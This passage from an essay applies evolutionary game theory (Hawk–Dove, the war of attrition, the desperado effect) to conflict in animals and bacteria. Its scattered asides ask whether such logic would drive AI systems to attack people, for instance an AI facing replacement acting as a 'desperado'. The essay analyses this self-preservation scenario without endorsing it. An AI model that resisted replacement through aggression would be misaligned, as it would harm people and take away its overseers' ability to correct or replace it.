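| Hawk | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 |

Suppose that a share h of the population plays Hawk and that animals meet at random. The average payoffs are

Hawk: h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V

Dove: (1 − h)V/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of being a Hawk:

(V − hC)/2

If C is greater than V, this advantage is positive when h is below V/C and negative when h is above it. Hawks spread while they have the advantage and decline when they lose it, so their share settles at V/C. The population may consist of lifelong Hawks and lifelong Doves in that proportion, or of identical animals that each escalate with probability V/C. If V is at least as large as C, the advantage never becomes negative, and every animal ends up playing Hawk.

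With V = 40 and C = 100, 40% of the animals play Hawk. A meeting becomes a fight only if both animals are Hawks, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of meetings. Hawks and Doves both average 12 points. If the Hawks' share rose to 50%, Hawks would average 5 points and Doves 10, so the Hawks' share would fall again.

Now suppose fighting becomes less dangerous and C falls to 50. The Hawks' share doubles to 80%, and 64% of meetings become fights. Each injury does half as much harm, but there are four times as many, so the average loss from injury doubles from 16 points per meeting to 32. The average payoff falls to 4. In this model, making fights safer lowers everyone's average payoff until C falls to V.

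Everyone would do better if all were Doves, since each would then average 20 points. But a single Hawk in such a population would get 40 points from every meeting, so its strategy would spread.

A model can test whether an argument is valid, but it can't establish what real animals do. In this model, competition produces fights even though the animals have no taste for fighting. Yet when C, the harm from losing a fight, is set at 100, 84% of meetings over a resource that both animals want end without a fight. If the model's assumptions hold, competition can be enough to cause conflict, but the amount of conflict depends on how harmful fighting is.

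### What the model says about emotion

V is the value of winning, C is the loss from injury, and h is the share of contestants that escalate. No term stands for anger, hatred or fear. The contestants don't have to think either. Game theory began as a theory of rational people, but in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, a short recollection of this work, Maynard Smith (1989) explains that when the theory is applied to animals, "natural selection replaces reason". A strategy is only a rule of behaviour, and it spreads if animals that follow it leave more young than others.

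Maynard Smith also recalls that ethologists of the time explained everything by motivation. He once pointed out that it would be silly to say an antelope killed by a cheetah had failed to escape because it did not want to. What an animal can do matters as well as what it wants. The Hawk–Dove model does not rule out emotion. Anger may make a deer escalate when escalation is worth the risk, but the model's predictions are the same whatever the deer feels.

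Rage could also be useful as a signal. In the 1973 simulation, the best response to a Hawk is to retreat immediately, so an animal that seems uncontrollably furious may win without fighting. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that animals could therefore gain by bluffing. If many animals fake rage, opponents that partly discount it will do better, and only a display that is hard to fake will keep working. They suggested that musth in male elephants might be such a display. During musth, a dark fluid runs down the elephant's face, and other elephants keep away.

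### The war of attrition

The Hawk–Dove game assumes that two Doves can settle their dispute quickly. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, asked how they could do so if neither can hurt the other. In his model, the war of attrition, whoever persists longer wins a prize worth V, and both sides lose the time and energy they spend. If one contestant will accept a loss of up to m₁ and the other only up to a smaller amount m₂, the contest ends when the second gives up after losing m₂. The winner gets V − m₂ and the loser gets −m₂.

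No fixed limit is stable. If every animal gave up at a cost of 10, one that held out to 11 would always win, so limits would rise. But once they passed V/2, contestants would lose more on average than they gained, and an animal that left at once would do better. The stable strategy is to choose a limit x at random from an exponential distribution:

f(x) = (1/V)e^(−x/V)

An animal does this if its chance of giving up in the next moment is the same however long it has waited. With V = 40, about 22% of animals give up before the cost reaches 10, while 37% are prepared to go past 40, which is more than the prize is worth. Going past 40 isn't a mistake, because the animal cannot recover the cost it has already incurred, and at every moment the expected gain from waiting a little longer exactly equals the expected cost.

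The average gain from the whole contest is therefore zero. An animal's limit averages 40 points, but the lower of two such limits averages 20, and both contestants lose that amount. Each wins the prize of 40 half the time, which only makes up for the loss. Together they use up the whole value of the prize without injuring each other, whereas the Hawk–Dove contestants lost an average of 16 points to injury when C was 100.

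Maynard Smith explained that V is the difference between winning and losing. If the loser can find a similar meal nearby, V is only the energy needed to find it, so animals don't necessarily use up all the energy in their food fighting over it.

The theory predicts that contests will vary greatly in length and that a contestant should hide how long it means to continue, because a rival that knew when it would leave could outlast it. Maynard Smith found some support in a study of Siamese fighting fish. Their contests varied greatly in length, and the eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

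Parker's observations of dung flies match the mathematics more closely. Males wait at cow pats for females, which arrive less often as the pat grows stale. The males' departure times followed the predicted distribution, and males that left early mated about as often as those that stayed. Many males compete here rather than two, but the same principle applies, because how long a male should wait depends on how long the others do.

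### Respect for ownership

Maynard Smith noted that rational contestants in a war of attrition would agree to toss a coin. Animals can get a similar result from any difference both can see, such as which arrived first. Suppose each animal escalates when it is the owner and retreats when it is the intruder, a strategy biologists call Bourgeois. If each is the owner half the time, with V = 40 and C = 100, both average 20 points and neither gets hurt. In such a population, a Hawk that fights in either role averages only 5 points and a Dove averages 10, so neither can spread.

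An owner can keep a resource without being stronger than its rival or valuing the resource more. Kummer put a male and a female hamadryas baboon together for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When the second male joined them, he avoided a conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later swapped the males' roles and used a different female, and again the male who had been with her first kept her. A difference in strength cannot explain both results.

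The opposite convention, in which every owner gives way to the intruder, also prevents fights and is also stable in the simple model. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only two species reported to behave this way, a social spider and a captive fish. They built a model in which animals without territories can wait for an owner to die instead of challenging one, and fights affect the number of rivals and vacancies. They started each population with no respect for ownership and tried 1,000 random combinations of death rates, fighting risks and chances to find territories. The animals came to respect ownership fully or partly in 592 cases, kept fighting in 398, and evolved the reverse convention in only 10. Because Kokko and colleagues drew the conditions at random, these counts don't estimate how often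 each outcome occurs in nature.

The model helps explain when animals do not respect ownership. Intruders keep challenging owners if they die young, rarely find another territory and run little risk in a fight. Kokko and colleagues call them "desperadoes" because they gain so little by waiting. In the simple game, respect for ownership also fails if V is greater than C, because an intruder then gains on average by fighting even an owner that is sure to fight back. Mistakes also cause conflict. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that when contestants settle disputes by a visible difference but cannot judge it reliably, each may think it has the advantage, and both escalate.

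Biologists still disagree about how often ownership alone decides a contest. Owners are often stronger or have more to lose, and either could explain why they win. Kokko and colleagues reply that many studies count only actual fights, which leaves out the intruders that respected ownership and never fought. In one study of fish, such intruders made up 95% of the cases. Why the reverse convention is rare isn't fully settled either. According to Florida State University's *Complex Games*, a summary by the mathematician Mike Mesterton-Gibbons, models in which owners and intruders keep swapping roles, or mistake who the owner is, do not seem to explain it completely.

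### Bystanders and reputation

In the basic Hawk–Dove game, animals don't watch each other's contests. In 2001 the biologist Rufus Johnstone added eavesdroppers, which play Dove against an animal that won its last contest and Hawk against one that lost. Scientific American's *Eavesdropping Increases Violence Among Animals* reported that he found more aggression than in the basic game, even though eavesdroppers avoid fighting recent winners. Winning makes an animal's next opponent more likely to back down, and Johnstone wrote that this advantage "effectively adds to the value of the contested resource".

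*Kin Selection and the Evolution of Social Information Use in Animal Conflict* (Baker, Dall and Rankin, 2012) gives formulas for the stable mixture. With V = 40 and C = 100, it contains 40% Hawks, 46% eavesdroppers and 14% Doves. About 33% of meetings become fights, up from 16% without eavesdroppers. Eavesdroppers avoid some fights, but the extra aggression outweighs this. Across the whole population, animals act aggressively about 63% of the time, and if they did so regardless of their opponent, about 40% of meetings would be fights rather than 33%.

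In Johnstone's model, an animal that fights for its reputation is fighting for future resources. Someone who saw only one fight, over a worthless prize, could easily mistake the animal's motive for what Hobbes called glory.

However, the result depends on the odd assumption that all the animals are equally strong, so a win is luck and doesn't predict how the winner would do next time. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2007), in *Social Eavesdropping*, let strength vary and assumed that the stronger animal always wins. Bystanders can then learn who is strong by watching fights, and weaker animals avoid challenging proven winners. Eavesdropping reduced aggression in their model, which covers groups of three. Dubois (2004) also predicted fewer Hawks when bystanders can steal the resource while others fight over it. Whether an audience makes violence more likely therefore depends on whether bystanders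 can learn who is strong and whether they can steal.

### Limits of the game

In the Hawk–Dove game, V and C are fixed, although real fighting can change both. Kokko and colleagues point out that a territory is worth less if its owner has to keep defending it, and that deadly fights create vacancies for animals that wait. C may also be different for an AI system that its operators can copy or restore. In addition, only the loser of a fight incurs C in the game. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt calculate that if winners incur C as well, the stable share of Hawks falls to V/(2C). With V = 40 and C = 100, 20% of animals would be Hawks and only 4% of meetings would lead to fights.

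Real rivals are seldom equal. Let p be the probability that a contestant wins an all-out fight. Against an opponent that is certain to escalate, fighting is better than retreating only if

pV − (1 − p)C > 0

or, rearranged, if p > C/(V + C). With V = 40 and C = 100, p must be above 71%. If both sides know that one has a 75% chance, the weaker can expect to lose 65 points on average by fighting, so it should retreat. Funnel-web spiders appear to settle contests in this way. They vibrate the web early in a dispute, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider leaves. Maynard Smith reports that gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser can turn it into a winner. How many species compare themselves with their opponents in this way is uncertain, and Mesterton-Gibbons argues that many seem to gather no information about their rivals at all.

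The formula V/C also applies to rivals from a single population, where a Hawk often meets other Hawks. Memorial University's *Evolutionary Game Theory* warns that the game does not model competition between two species, so the 40% is not the chance that an AI system would attack a town. The system and the residents would know which side they were on, and Maynard Smith and Parker showed that such a visible difference makes the random mixture unstable. One side would escalate and the other would give way, but the game alone does not determine which.

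Finally, contestants in the game cannot negotiate or enforce agreements. They cannot agree to divide the resource, pay each other to leave or promise not to fight. With V = 40 and C = 100, two rivals who split the resource would get 20 points each instead of an average of 12.

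## Bacteria and sea anemones, which fight without a brain

Bacteria cannot negotiate, and as single cells without nerves they cannot be angry, so they are a good test of whether killing requires emotion. They kill each other on a large scale. One of their weapons is a poisoned needle. *Bacterial weaponry and the ecological factors of competitive success* (Gee and Sharp, 2026) cites an estimate that bacteria in a laboratory mouse fire about a billion of these needles a minute in each gram of faeces.

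### Two weapons and what they cost

Many strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* make colicins, toxic proteins that drift away from the cell and kill related bacteria. A colicin binds to a protein on the target's surface that normally imports a nutrient, such as iron or a vitamin, and the target's transport system pulls the toxin through the outer membrane. Some colicins cut up the target's DNA, while others make a hole in its inner membrane. A gene next to the toxin gene codes for an immunity protein, which protects cells of the attacking strain.

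An *E. coli* cell must burst to release a colicin because it has no channel for exporting one. *Inflammation Fuels Colicin Ib-Dependent Competition of Salmonella Serovar Typhimurium and E. coli* reports that about 30% of natural *E. coli* populations still make colicins. Usually only a small fraction of the cells make them, and their genetically identical neighbours benefit.

That fraction can become a large majority when the cells are under attack. Granato and Foster (2020), in *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, exposed *E. coli* to a rival strain's DNA-cutting colicin and used fluorescent markers to distinguish cells that burst themselves from cells that the toxin killed. At one dose, about 85% burst themselves. They lost little by doing so, because similar cells that could not burst died from the toxin anyway. A cell that is certain to die will have no more offspring,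 so natural selection can favour bursting even if it helps the surviving relatives only slightly.

The poisoned needle is part of the type VI secretion system, which works like a spring-loaded spear gun. The cell assembles a tube with a toxic spike at its tip inside a sheath, and anchors both to its membrane. The sheath then contracts and drives the tube into a neighbouring cell. The attacker survives and can reuse some of the parts, but it must be touching its target.

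Researchers disagree about how much this weapon costs. Gee and Sharp report a prediction that the cost is small or even zero. Smith, Vettiger and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of the type VI secretion system as a disintegration weapon*, think that firing probably uses a lot of material and energy. In their simulation, an attacker grows at the rate

g(1 − sn)

where g is the growth rate of an unarmed cell, n is the number of shots per hour and s is the share of growth lost per hourly shot. With s = 0.001, a cell that fires 50 times an hour grows 5% more slowly than an unarmed one, and a cell that fires 150 times grows 15% more slowly.

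Heavy firing could make the attackers lose to unarmed cells. Dead cells piled up along the border between the two strains and shielded the living ones behind them, so extra shots slowed the attackers' growth without killing many more rivals. Toxins that quickly burst their victims removed the barrier. In a laboratory test of this prediction, about 30 times as many *E. coli* survived when the attacker's toxin burst cells slowly as when it burst them quickly.

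### Which rivals bacteria attack, and when

A bacterium gains little food by killing a neighbour that eats something else, so Bakkeren and colleagues expect weapons to be most useful against close competitors for the same nutrients. Colicins fit this expectation because they bind to surface proteins that usually only fairly close relatives have. The spear gun can hit many more species, but the cells within its reach often need the same food. Very common strains may be an exception, since they can gain by poisoning everything around them. Bacteria do tend to make their broad-spectrum toxins when they are numerous.

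Bacteria also make most of their toxins only under certain conditions, such as a shortage of nutrients. *Nutrient-responsive regulation determines biodiversity in a colicin-mediated bacterial community* traced this link in *E. coli* to a protein called CsrA, which helps control both the cell's use of carbon and its release of toxins called colicins. The rate of release determined whether a strain vulnerable to the toxin survived alongside the attackers or died out.

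DNA damage can also trigger an attack, because it starts an emergency repair programme, called the SOS response, which switches on the colicin genes too. Crowding can trigger one through quorum sensing. Each cell releases a small molecule and responds to its concentration, which rises as the cells multiply.

Nutrient shortage and cell damage can both mean that a competitor is near. According to the competition sensing hypothesis, which Westhoff, Kloosterman and colleagues (2021) discuss in *Competition sensing changes antibiotic production in Streptomyces*, bacteria use these signs to avoid wasting resources on toxins when there is no threat. A cell can do this without recognising a rival, by reacting to the harm that rivals usually cause.

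Scarcer food does not always lead to more killing, however. *The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare via the regulation of bacteriocins* (Niehus, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which bacteria invested most in toxins when food was moderately scarce. When a few cells had plenty of food, they did better by outgrowing their rivals than by poisoning them. When food was very scarce, they could not make enough toxin to matter.

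### Attacking always or answering an attack

Niehus and colleagues built the model to find out which rule for making toxins would evolve. Two strains start in the same patch and share its food. Each can divert some of its resources from growth to a toxin that harms only the other strain. After 24 hours the surviving cells scatter and settle new patches. A strain spreads if it produces more cells than its competitors across all the patches, so a strain that beats its neighbour can still lose overall if it gives up too much of its own growth to do so.

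Some bacterial strains make toxin at a constant rate. They do best against each other by putting 35% of their resources into it. But if the toxin is very effective, each strain gains by putting in more than its rival, and the escalation can continue until whole populations die out.

Other strains change their toxin production in response to low nutrients, crowding or damage from the rival's toxin. For each of these cues, Niehus and colleagues found rules that could displace every constant strategy, because the cells saved energy by making large amounts of toxin only at certain times. They then let strains that used the same cue evolve against one another, with these results:

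| Cue for making toxin | Investment before the cue | Investment after the cue |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant production) | 35% | 35% |
| Low nutrients | 5% | 50% |
| Crowding | 11% | 60% |
| The rival's toxin | 1% | 73% |

Bacterial strains that respond to a rival's toxin make almost no toxin of their own until they are hit, and then make more than any of the other strains. When two of these responsive strains meet, neither triggers the other's toxin production, and both grow well. Retaliators in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation keep the peace with each other in the same way.

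It did not last in a mixed population. When all three kinds of regulated strain competed in more than two million contests, the strains that answered attacks won. Their opponents attacked when food ran low or the patch filled up, provoked or not. The winners hit back hard and stopped making toxin once the opponent was nearly gone, which left them more energy for growth.

Retaliation was also the best of the three rules against a range of constant attackers. But when Niehus and colleagues cut the contest from 24 hours to six, retaliation lost its advantage over the other two, because there was no longer time to benefit from stopping production. All three still beat constant production. Retaliation was therefore most useful when the winner had a long period without rivals afterward, as *E. coli* sometimes does in the gut.

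Retaliation with the spear gun has a different weakness. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects people with weakened defences, fires back from the point on its surface where a needle struck. Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, simulated cells that fired one shot for each hit they took. They usually lost to cells that fired constantly in random directions, because they always fired second. They also lost to unarmed cells, which never triggered the weapon and did not use resources to carry one.

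Cells that fired back twice for each hit they took beat the random attackers at every firing rate and density in the simulation. The advantage vanished when a single hit was enough to kill, because a victim can retaliate only if it survives. Similarly, Hawks took over in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation when one dangerous move nearly always caused serious injury. Smith and colleagues then observed real *P. aeruginosa* and found that it fires several times for each attack.

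### Provocation without anger

If damage makes a cell more aggressive, attacking it can leave the attacker worse off. Gonzalez, Sabnis and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Costs and benefits of provocation in bacterial warfare*, using mathematical models and *E. coli* strains that carried different toxins called colicins. Some colicins switch on a rival's own toxin production. When the researchers grew two colonies side by side, a strain with one of these colicins suffered a strong counterattack and did worse than a strain whose colicin did not provoke the same rival.

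The result changed when there were three strains. One strain's colicin provoked the other two into releasing more toxin, and if those two were closer to each other than to the provoker, they mostly harmed each other. Dunning's *Bacteria can ‘divide and conquer’ to vanquish their enemies* describes mixed colonies in which the provoking strain was resistant to both rivals' toxins. Even then, it took over only if it could set the other two against each other. Gonzalez and colleagues found that low doses of certain antibiotics could have a similar effect, and suggested using them to make harmful bacteria kill one another.

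A weak attack can provoke more retaliation than a strong one. At the highest dose of toxin in Granato and Foster's experiment, only about 6% of the cells burst, because most died before they could respond. A weaker dose gave the cells more time to react, and 85% burst. However, *The Weak Shall Inherit* compared several colicins and found that the more toxic ones also switched on rivals' toxins more strongly, with a correlation of 0.84. The strength of retaliation therefore depends on both the type of toxin and the dose.

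Some toxins cause little or no retaliation. In Granato and Foster's experiments, a colicin that makes holes in the membrane did not switch on the rival's colicin genes, whereas one that cuts DNA did. Niehus and colleagues suggest that selection may favour "silent" toxins because they do not provoke retaliation. Retaliation can thus affect which weapons evolve, even though bacteria do not expect or fear it.

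*E. coli* can hit back at the wrong target because its repair system responds to broken DNA and cannot identify what broke it. The cell releases its toxin in much the same way whether the damage came from a neighbour, a distant colony or an antibiotic. In people, misdirected retaliation looks like a typical result of rage, but the bacterial example shows that retaliation, even when excessive or misdirected, is not evidence of anger.

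Bacteria can also attack unprovoked. *Bacteria use collective behavior to generate diverse combat strategies* found that some *E. coli* cells with poor prospects of reproducing release toxins called colicins even when there is no threat, so the toxins are already in place when a competitor arrives.

### When weapons do not pay

Gee and Sharp found that some studies conclude that colicins and similar toxins do much to determine which strains of bacteria live in a community, while others conclude that they have little or no effect. If competition for food were enough to make bacteria fight, a strain with such a weapon should benefit from it wherever it met a close competitor, which the studies do not consistently show.

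Gee and Sharp attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the surroundings. A colicin is useless against a cell that lacks the protein it binds to, and bacteria make more or less of that protein as conditions change. Colicin Ib enters through a protein that imports iron. It affects competition between *E. coli* and *Salmonella* only when the gut is inflamed, because an inflamed gut withholds iron and the bacteria respond by making more of the importer. At other times, both species may still need the same nutrients, but the colicin gives the bacteria that produce it little advantage.

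A weapon's success also depends on how many attackers carry it. Booth, Smith and Foster (2023), in *The evolution of short- and long-range weapons for bacterial competition*, simulated a small group of attackers arriving in an established population, where they made up 10% of the cells. Attackers with a contact weapon could spread, but those with a drifting toxin never did, because there were too few of them to build up a lethal concentration. Experiments with *P. aeruginosa* supported this prediction. The long-range weapon was devastating when attackers were numerous and dense, while the short-range weapon also worked when they were rare.

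A contact weapon cannot harm a rival that the attacker never touches. Gee and Sharp report that one such weapon was 10,000 times more effective when the bacteria could swim. Many *E. coli* strains carry no colicins, and *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* cites this as a sign that releasing them is not always beneficial.

These cases count against the idea that competition alone produces attacks, but not equally, since a strain that releases a toxin to no effect has still attacked. The better evidence is the bacteria that keep their weapons switched off and the modelled strains that invest in growth when food is plentiful, because both could do more harm than they do.

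### What sea anemones assess

Beadlet anemones, the red blobs common on rocky shores, have nerves but no brain, yet they fight over space. The Sea Watch Foundation describes how an anemone inflates blue swellings full of stinging cells at the base of its tentacles, stretches up and slams them down on its rival. Pieces of stinging tissue tear off and stick to the victim. The attacker may also be injured, so in Hawk–Dove terms the winner can be harmed too.

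Rudin and Briffa (2011, *The logical polyp*) staged contests between these anemones to find out what decides the winner. Some contests ended without stinging. Fighting ability was related to body size, the size of the stinging capsules or how well an anemone landed its blows, depending on how the animals fought. They also examined how long the contests lasted and how their intensity changed, because these can show what a contestant is responding to.

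An animal that compares itself with its rival can leave as soon as it finds the rival stronger, as the lighter funnel-web spider does. An animal that assesses only itself continues until its own effort or injuries become too great. The anemones appeared to assess only themselves, and to use different rules in contests with and without stinging. This is closer to the war of attrition than to the spiders' contests. If anemones do assess only themselves, a show of strength would do little to deter one, and it would give up only after some effort or injury.

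In *Is boldness a resource-holding potential trait?*, Rudin and Briffa measured how long anemones took to reopen their tentacles after being startled. Each anemone's recovery time was fairly consistent, and those that later won fights had recovered faster beforehand than those that lost. This does not show that some anemones have a greater appetite for fighting, because an anemone in better condition might both recover faster and fight better.

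### Whether "warfare" is only a metaphor

Biologists describe bacteria with words such as war, suicide and provocation, and one of the researchers behind the provocation experiments compared the bacteria's tactics to Machiavelli's. A critic could object that this is only chemistry described in words taken from human conflict. Bacteria also release waste that happens to poison their neighbours, and nobody calls that an attack.

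Booth and colleagues define weapons as traits that "evolved to injure and harm competitors". The spear gun fits this definition well, because a poisoned needle that fires back at an attacker is hard to explain as waste disposal. Some cases are less clear. Gee and Sharp discuss a proposal that colicin genes mainly preserve themselves, because a cell that loses them also loses its immunity and can die from its relatives' toxin. Another weapon, a filament on the cell's surface that delivers a toxin once it binds to a neighbour, also helps related cells stick together and may serve partly as a signal.

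The objection is right that bacteria do not plan attacks or want to kill their neighbours, and the vocabulary should not suggest that they do. But aggression, in the sense of behaviour that harms a rival, does not require such intentions.

Bacteria are much weaker evidence about where a readiness to kill comes from. They have weapons because, over many generations, lineages that killed under the right conditions left more descendants. Zador and LeCun could accept this and still argue that machines have no such ancestry, unless selection also acts on AI systems. Bacteria cannot work out that a neighbour's death would leave them more sugar, so they are not evidence of whether an agent without inherited weapons would reach the same result by planning, as Russell's coffee robot does.

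## Fig wasps and other animals that fight to the death

The males of some fig wasp species fight to the death. Fig wasps are tiny insects that develop inside figs, and in many species the males have no wings. A wingless male mates in the fig where he grew up and dies there, while the females he mates with fly off to lay their eggs in other figs. *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives*, by West, Pen and Griffin, describes the most violent species, whose males have armoured bodies and huge jaws that can cut off a rival's legs or head.

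Other male fig wasps have wings and can leave the fig. *Sexual selection on population-level mating opportunities drives morph ratios* (Cook, 2021) examines an Australian species with both winged and wingless males. The 114 figs in the sample held about two of these wasps each, so a female often had no wingless male nearby. About 84% of the females flew off unmated, and about 84% of the males had wings and could mate with them outside. A winged male can look elsewhere for mates, but a wingless male's chances of mating depend almost entirely on the females in one fig.

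### Fighting ability and assessment

Fighting ability is how likely a contestant is to win an all-out fight. It depends on things such as size, weapons and energy reserves. Assessment means gathering information about relative fighting ability before or during a contest.

Parker's work on dung flies also led him to study assessment. In *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he recalls being depressed that Maynard Smith and Price had published on animal contests while his own paper was still a draft. But the contestants in their model were equal in every respect, whereas among the flies he had watched, one rival was usually larger or already had the female. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, explain that Parker saw harmless pushing and display as ways for animals to find out who would win a serious fight. He expected contests to become dangerous mainly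 when the rivals were too similar for these tests to show who would win.

Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar turned this idea into the sequential assessment game. Each round of a contest gives both animals a rough reading of the difference in their fighting ability, and each animal averages its readings. If the errors are independent, halving the error in the average takes four times as many readings. An animal gives up when it is sure enough that it is the weaker one. Large differences become clear quickly, so the longest fights should be between closely matched animals.

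Contests between males of a small cichlid fish broadly agreed with the model. The males began with displays that took little effort and revealed little, and used more demanding, more informative behaviour later, in long fights when the two were similar. But Leimar and McNamara acknowledge that some animals may learn only about their own condition, as beadlet anemones seem to. *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, a meta-analysis, discusses why such self-assessment is common in species that lose a lot by fighting. One possible reason is that the prize matters too much to give up. Some male fig wasps do not quit even when they face a stronger opponent.

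### The value of the future

Why a male would fight on against a stronger opponent is easiest to see in a single choice. V is again the value of the disputed resource, here the females in the fig. Let F be the value of the future, which is what a contestant can still expect to gain if it gives up and survives. A male that retreats gets F. A male that fights wins with probability p and gets V + F, or dies and gets nothing. Fighting is better if

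p(V + F) > F

or, rearranged, if

V > F(1 − p)/p

In an even fight p is 1/2, so V must be greater than F. An animal whose future is worth 100 should risk its life only for a prize worth more than 100. If its future is worth 10, any prize above 10 is enough. A weaker animal with one chance in four of winning needs a prize worth more than three times its future, so more than 300 in the first case and more than 30 in the second. As F approaches zero, almost any prize justifies fighting at almost any odds. This is the Hawk–Dove condition for unequal rivals with F in place of C, because an animal that dies loses its future.

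The inequality simplifies the model in Enquist and Leimar's *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), which extended the sequential assessment game so that a fight could end in death as well as surrender. They found that the balance between V and F was an important factor, and that fatal fighting evolves when the prize is worth about as much as the future or more. The inequality treats the fight as a single choice, and assumes that the animal knows p, that its opponent will fight back and that neither can leave halfway. In the full model, an animal learns about its chances as it fights, so one with a long future can start a fight and leave if it discovers that it is losing. An animal with almost no future has little reason to leave, however badly the fight is going.

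Newly emerged honeybee queens are in this position. At most one can inherit the colony, and they fight to the death even though they are probably related. Male bowl and doily spiders fight over females' webs, which are valuable because they are hard to find. A version of the model fitted to the spiders' contests predicted whether a fight would end in a fatal injury or a retreat.

Maynard Smith and Price emphasised retaliation as the reason for restraint, but Leimar and McNamara argue from these cases that the value of the rest of an animal's life, F, matters most. Leimar is partly judging his own model, but the logic is sound. A rival that kills an animal takes away no more than F, so the threat of death may restrain a stag with years of breeding ahead but do very little to restrain a fig wasp. Weapons differ similarly. In many species, short, sharp horns or tusks evolved into larger structures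 that males use for display and pushing, whereas the stings of honeybee queens and the jaws of fighting fig wasps evolved to do damage.

### The desperado effect

An animal can also have a poor future because of a convention that other animals follow, such as respect for ownership. In the Hawk–Dove game, this convention is stable as long as C is greater than V. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that the convention changes both V and C. Where animals respect ownership, a territory stays with its owner for a long time, so V goes up. An animal without a territory can breed only if it finds a vacant one, so it has little to lose by dying, and C goes down. The animals left with nothing under the convention therefore have the most reason to break it, which Grafen called the desperado effect.

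Suppose a territory is worth 100. If an intruder's chance of finding a vacancy elsewhere is worth 50, the intruder should attack only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning. If vacancies become so rare that its prospects elsewhere are worth 1, a chance of about 1% is enough. Owners may then have to fight even much weaker challengers, because showing their strength will not deter an intruder that has no better option.

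The effect requires territories to last, breeding to depend on having one, and vacancies to be rare. None of these conditions holds for male speckled wood butterflies, which hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor. A patch may vanish within two hours while others appear, so Grafen thought the males could still respect ownership. Later observations raised doubts about whether they do. Leimar and McNamara report that owners that left for a while usually returned and retook their patch from the new occupant after a contest in the air.

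Conventions based on size can fail in the same way, since the smallest adult would always have to yield. A convention that favours older animals is less likely to fail because young animals will benefit from it if they live long enough. One that favours the young would break down because old animals could never expect to win again.

Grafen also explained why desperate intruders might look peaceful. An intruder searching for a vacancy or a weak owner may approach many territories and leave most of them immediately. An observer would record many peaceful retreats and perhaps one real fight, although all were part of the same search. The effect depends on the loser's prospects rather than its species, so it might apply to an AI system facing replacement, but the best evidence about it comes from insects.

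### Ant queens that do not fight back

*Aphaenogaster senilis* is a Mediterranean ant whose colonies have a single queen. If she dies, the workers raise a few replacement queens, all full sisters, and only one survives. A later-born queen cannot fly away and has almost no chance of breeding elsewhere, so she seems to have little to lose by fighting to the death.

Cronin and Monnin (2009), in *Bourgeois queens and high stakes games in the ant Aphaenogaster senilis*, tested whether new queens of this species fight each other. They removed the queens from 30 colonies and divided each colony in two, making 60 queenless groups. In half of the groups, they cut off one jaw of the first new queen to emerge, so that she could hardly bite. One queen outlived the other in 50 groups. The first to emerge was the survivor in 78% of the groups where she had lost a jaw and 74% of those where she had not,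 so the injury made no detectable difference.

The first-born queens often bit their younger sisters or stood over them, sometimes for more than half an hour. Contrary to what the desperado effect predicts, the queens under attack crouched or lay flat and never fought back, even though workers later tore many of the losers apart.

In *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives* (2010), Cronin and Monnin proposed an explanation based on kinship. Relatedness, r, measures how likely two animals are to share a gene through common descent, and for full sisters in this ant it is 0.75. A queen that gives in and dies still passes on genes through her sister's offspring, which makes the outcome worth 0.75V to her. If the sisters are equally strong and one of them always survives, fighting is worth

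½V + ½(0.75V) = 0.875V

so she should fight. But a fight might kill both queens and leave the colony with none. If the chance of this is d, fighting is worth only 0.875V(1 − d), and giving in is better once d is greater than 1/7, or about 14%. An unrelated queen would have no such reason to give in, and unrelated queens that found a nest together do fight in several other ant species.

The explanation is plausible, but Cronin and Monnin built the model to fit behaviour they had already seen. They add that workers might influence the younger queen by controlling how much food she gets as a larva. The model also assumes that a queen that does not fight will certainly die, but second-born queens inherited the colony in 12 of the 50 groups. Cronin and Monnin had watched ten of these winners, and in six cases the older sister had been dominant. A younger queen may therefore have less need to fight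 than the model implies. If giving in leaves her a 24% chance of inheriting, it is the better choice once the risk of both queens dying reaches about 7%.

### Fighting relatives

Kinship does not always prevent killing. Cronin and Monnin give a condition from Enquist and Leimar's work under which relatives should fight to the death:

F/V < 1 − r

For relatives with r = 0.5, the condition holds only if the future, F, is worth less than half the prize. If the animals have no future outside the contest, F is zero and the condition holds for any r below 1.

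Fig wasps have another reason not to spare their brothers. West and colleagues explain that wingless males compete only with the other males in their fig. Suppose four brothers share a fig with ten females. If one brother spares another, the survivor takes matings that his brothers would otherwise have had. Sparing him produces no extra offspring for the family, because there are still only ten females.

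Biologists tested this prediction in 25 species from Malaysian figs by collecting the males after the females had left and scoring their injuries. A lost antenna counted for half a point, and a lost head with the insides torn out counted for eight. Average scores ranged from almost zero to about 5.5. They estimated relatedness from the proportion of males, because a mother that lays alone in a fig produces relatively few sons. Their analysis also allowed for the species' shared ancestry. Injury scores did not vary significantly with relatedness. Injuries were worse in species where fewer females developed in each fig, and the number of females accounted for about 28% of the variation. This fits the theory, since a male with few possible mates has more at stake in each fight.

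The result does not show that male fig wasps readily kill their brothers. Cook, Reuter and colleagues note in *Fighting in fig wasps* that brothers may rarely grow up in the same fig, or may avoid fighting when they do. Males may also be unable to recognise kin. Close relatives do fight in some other insects with similar mating habits. *The dynamics of male-male competition in Cardiocondyla obscurior ants* describes wingless males that mate inside the nest where they were born. These males seize rivals and smear them with a secretion, and workers kill the smeared males within minutes or hours.

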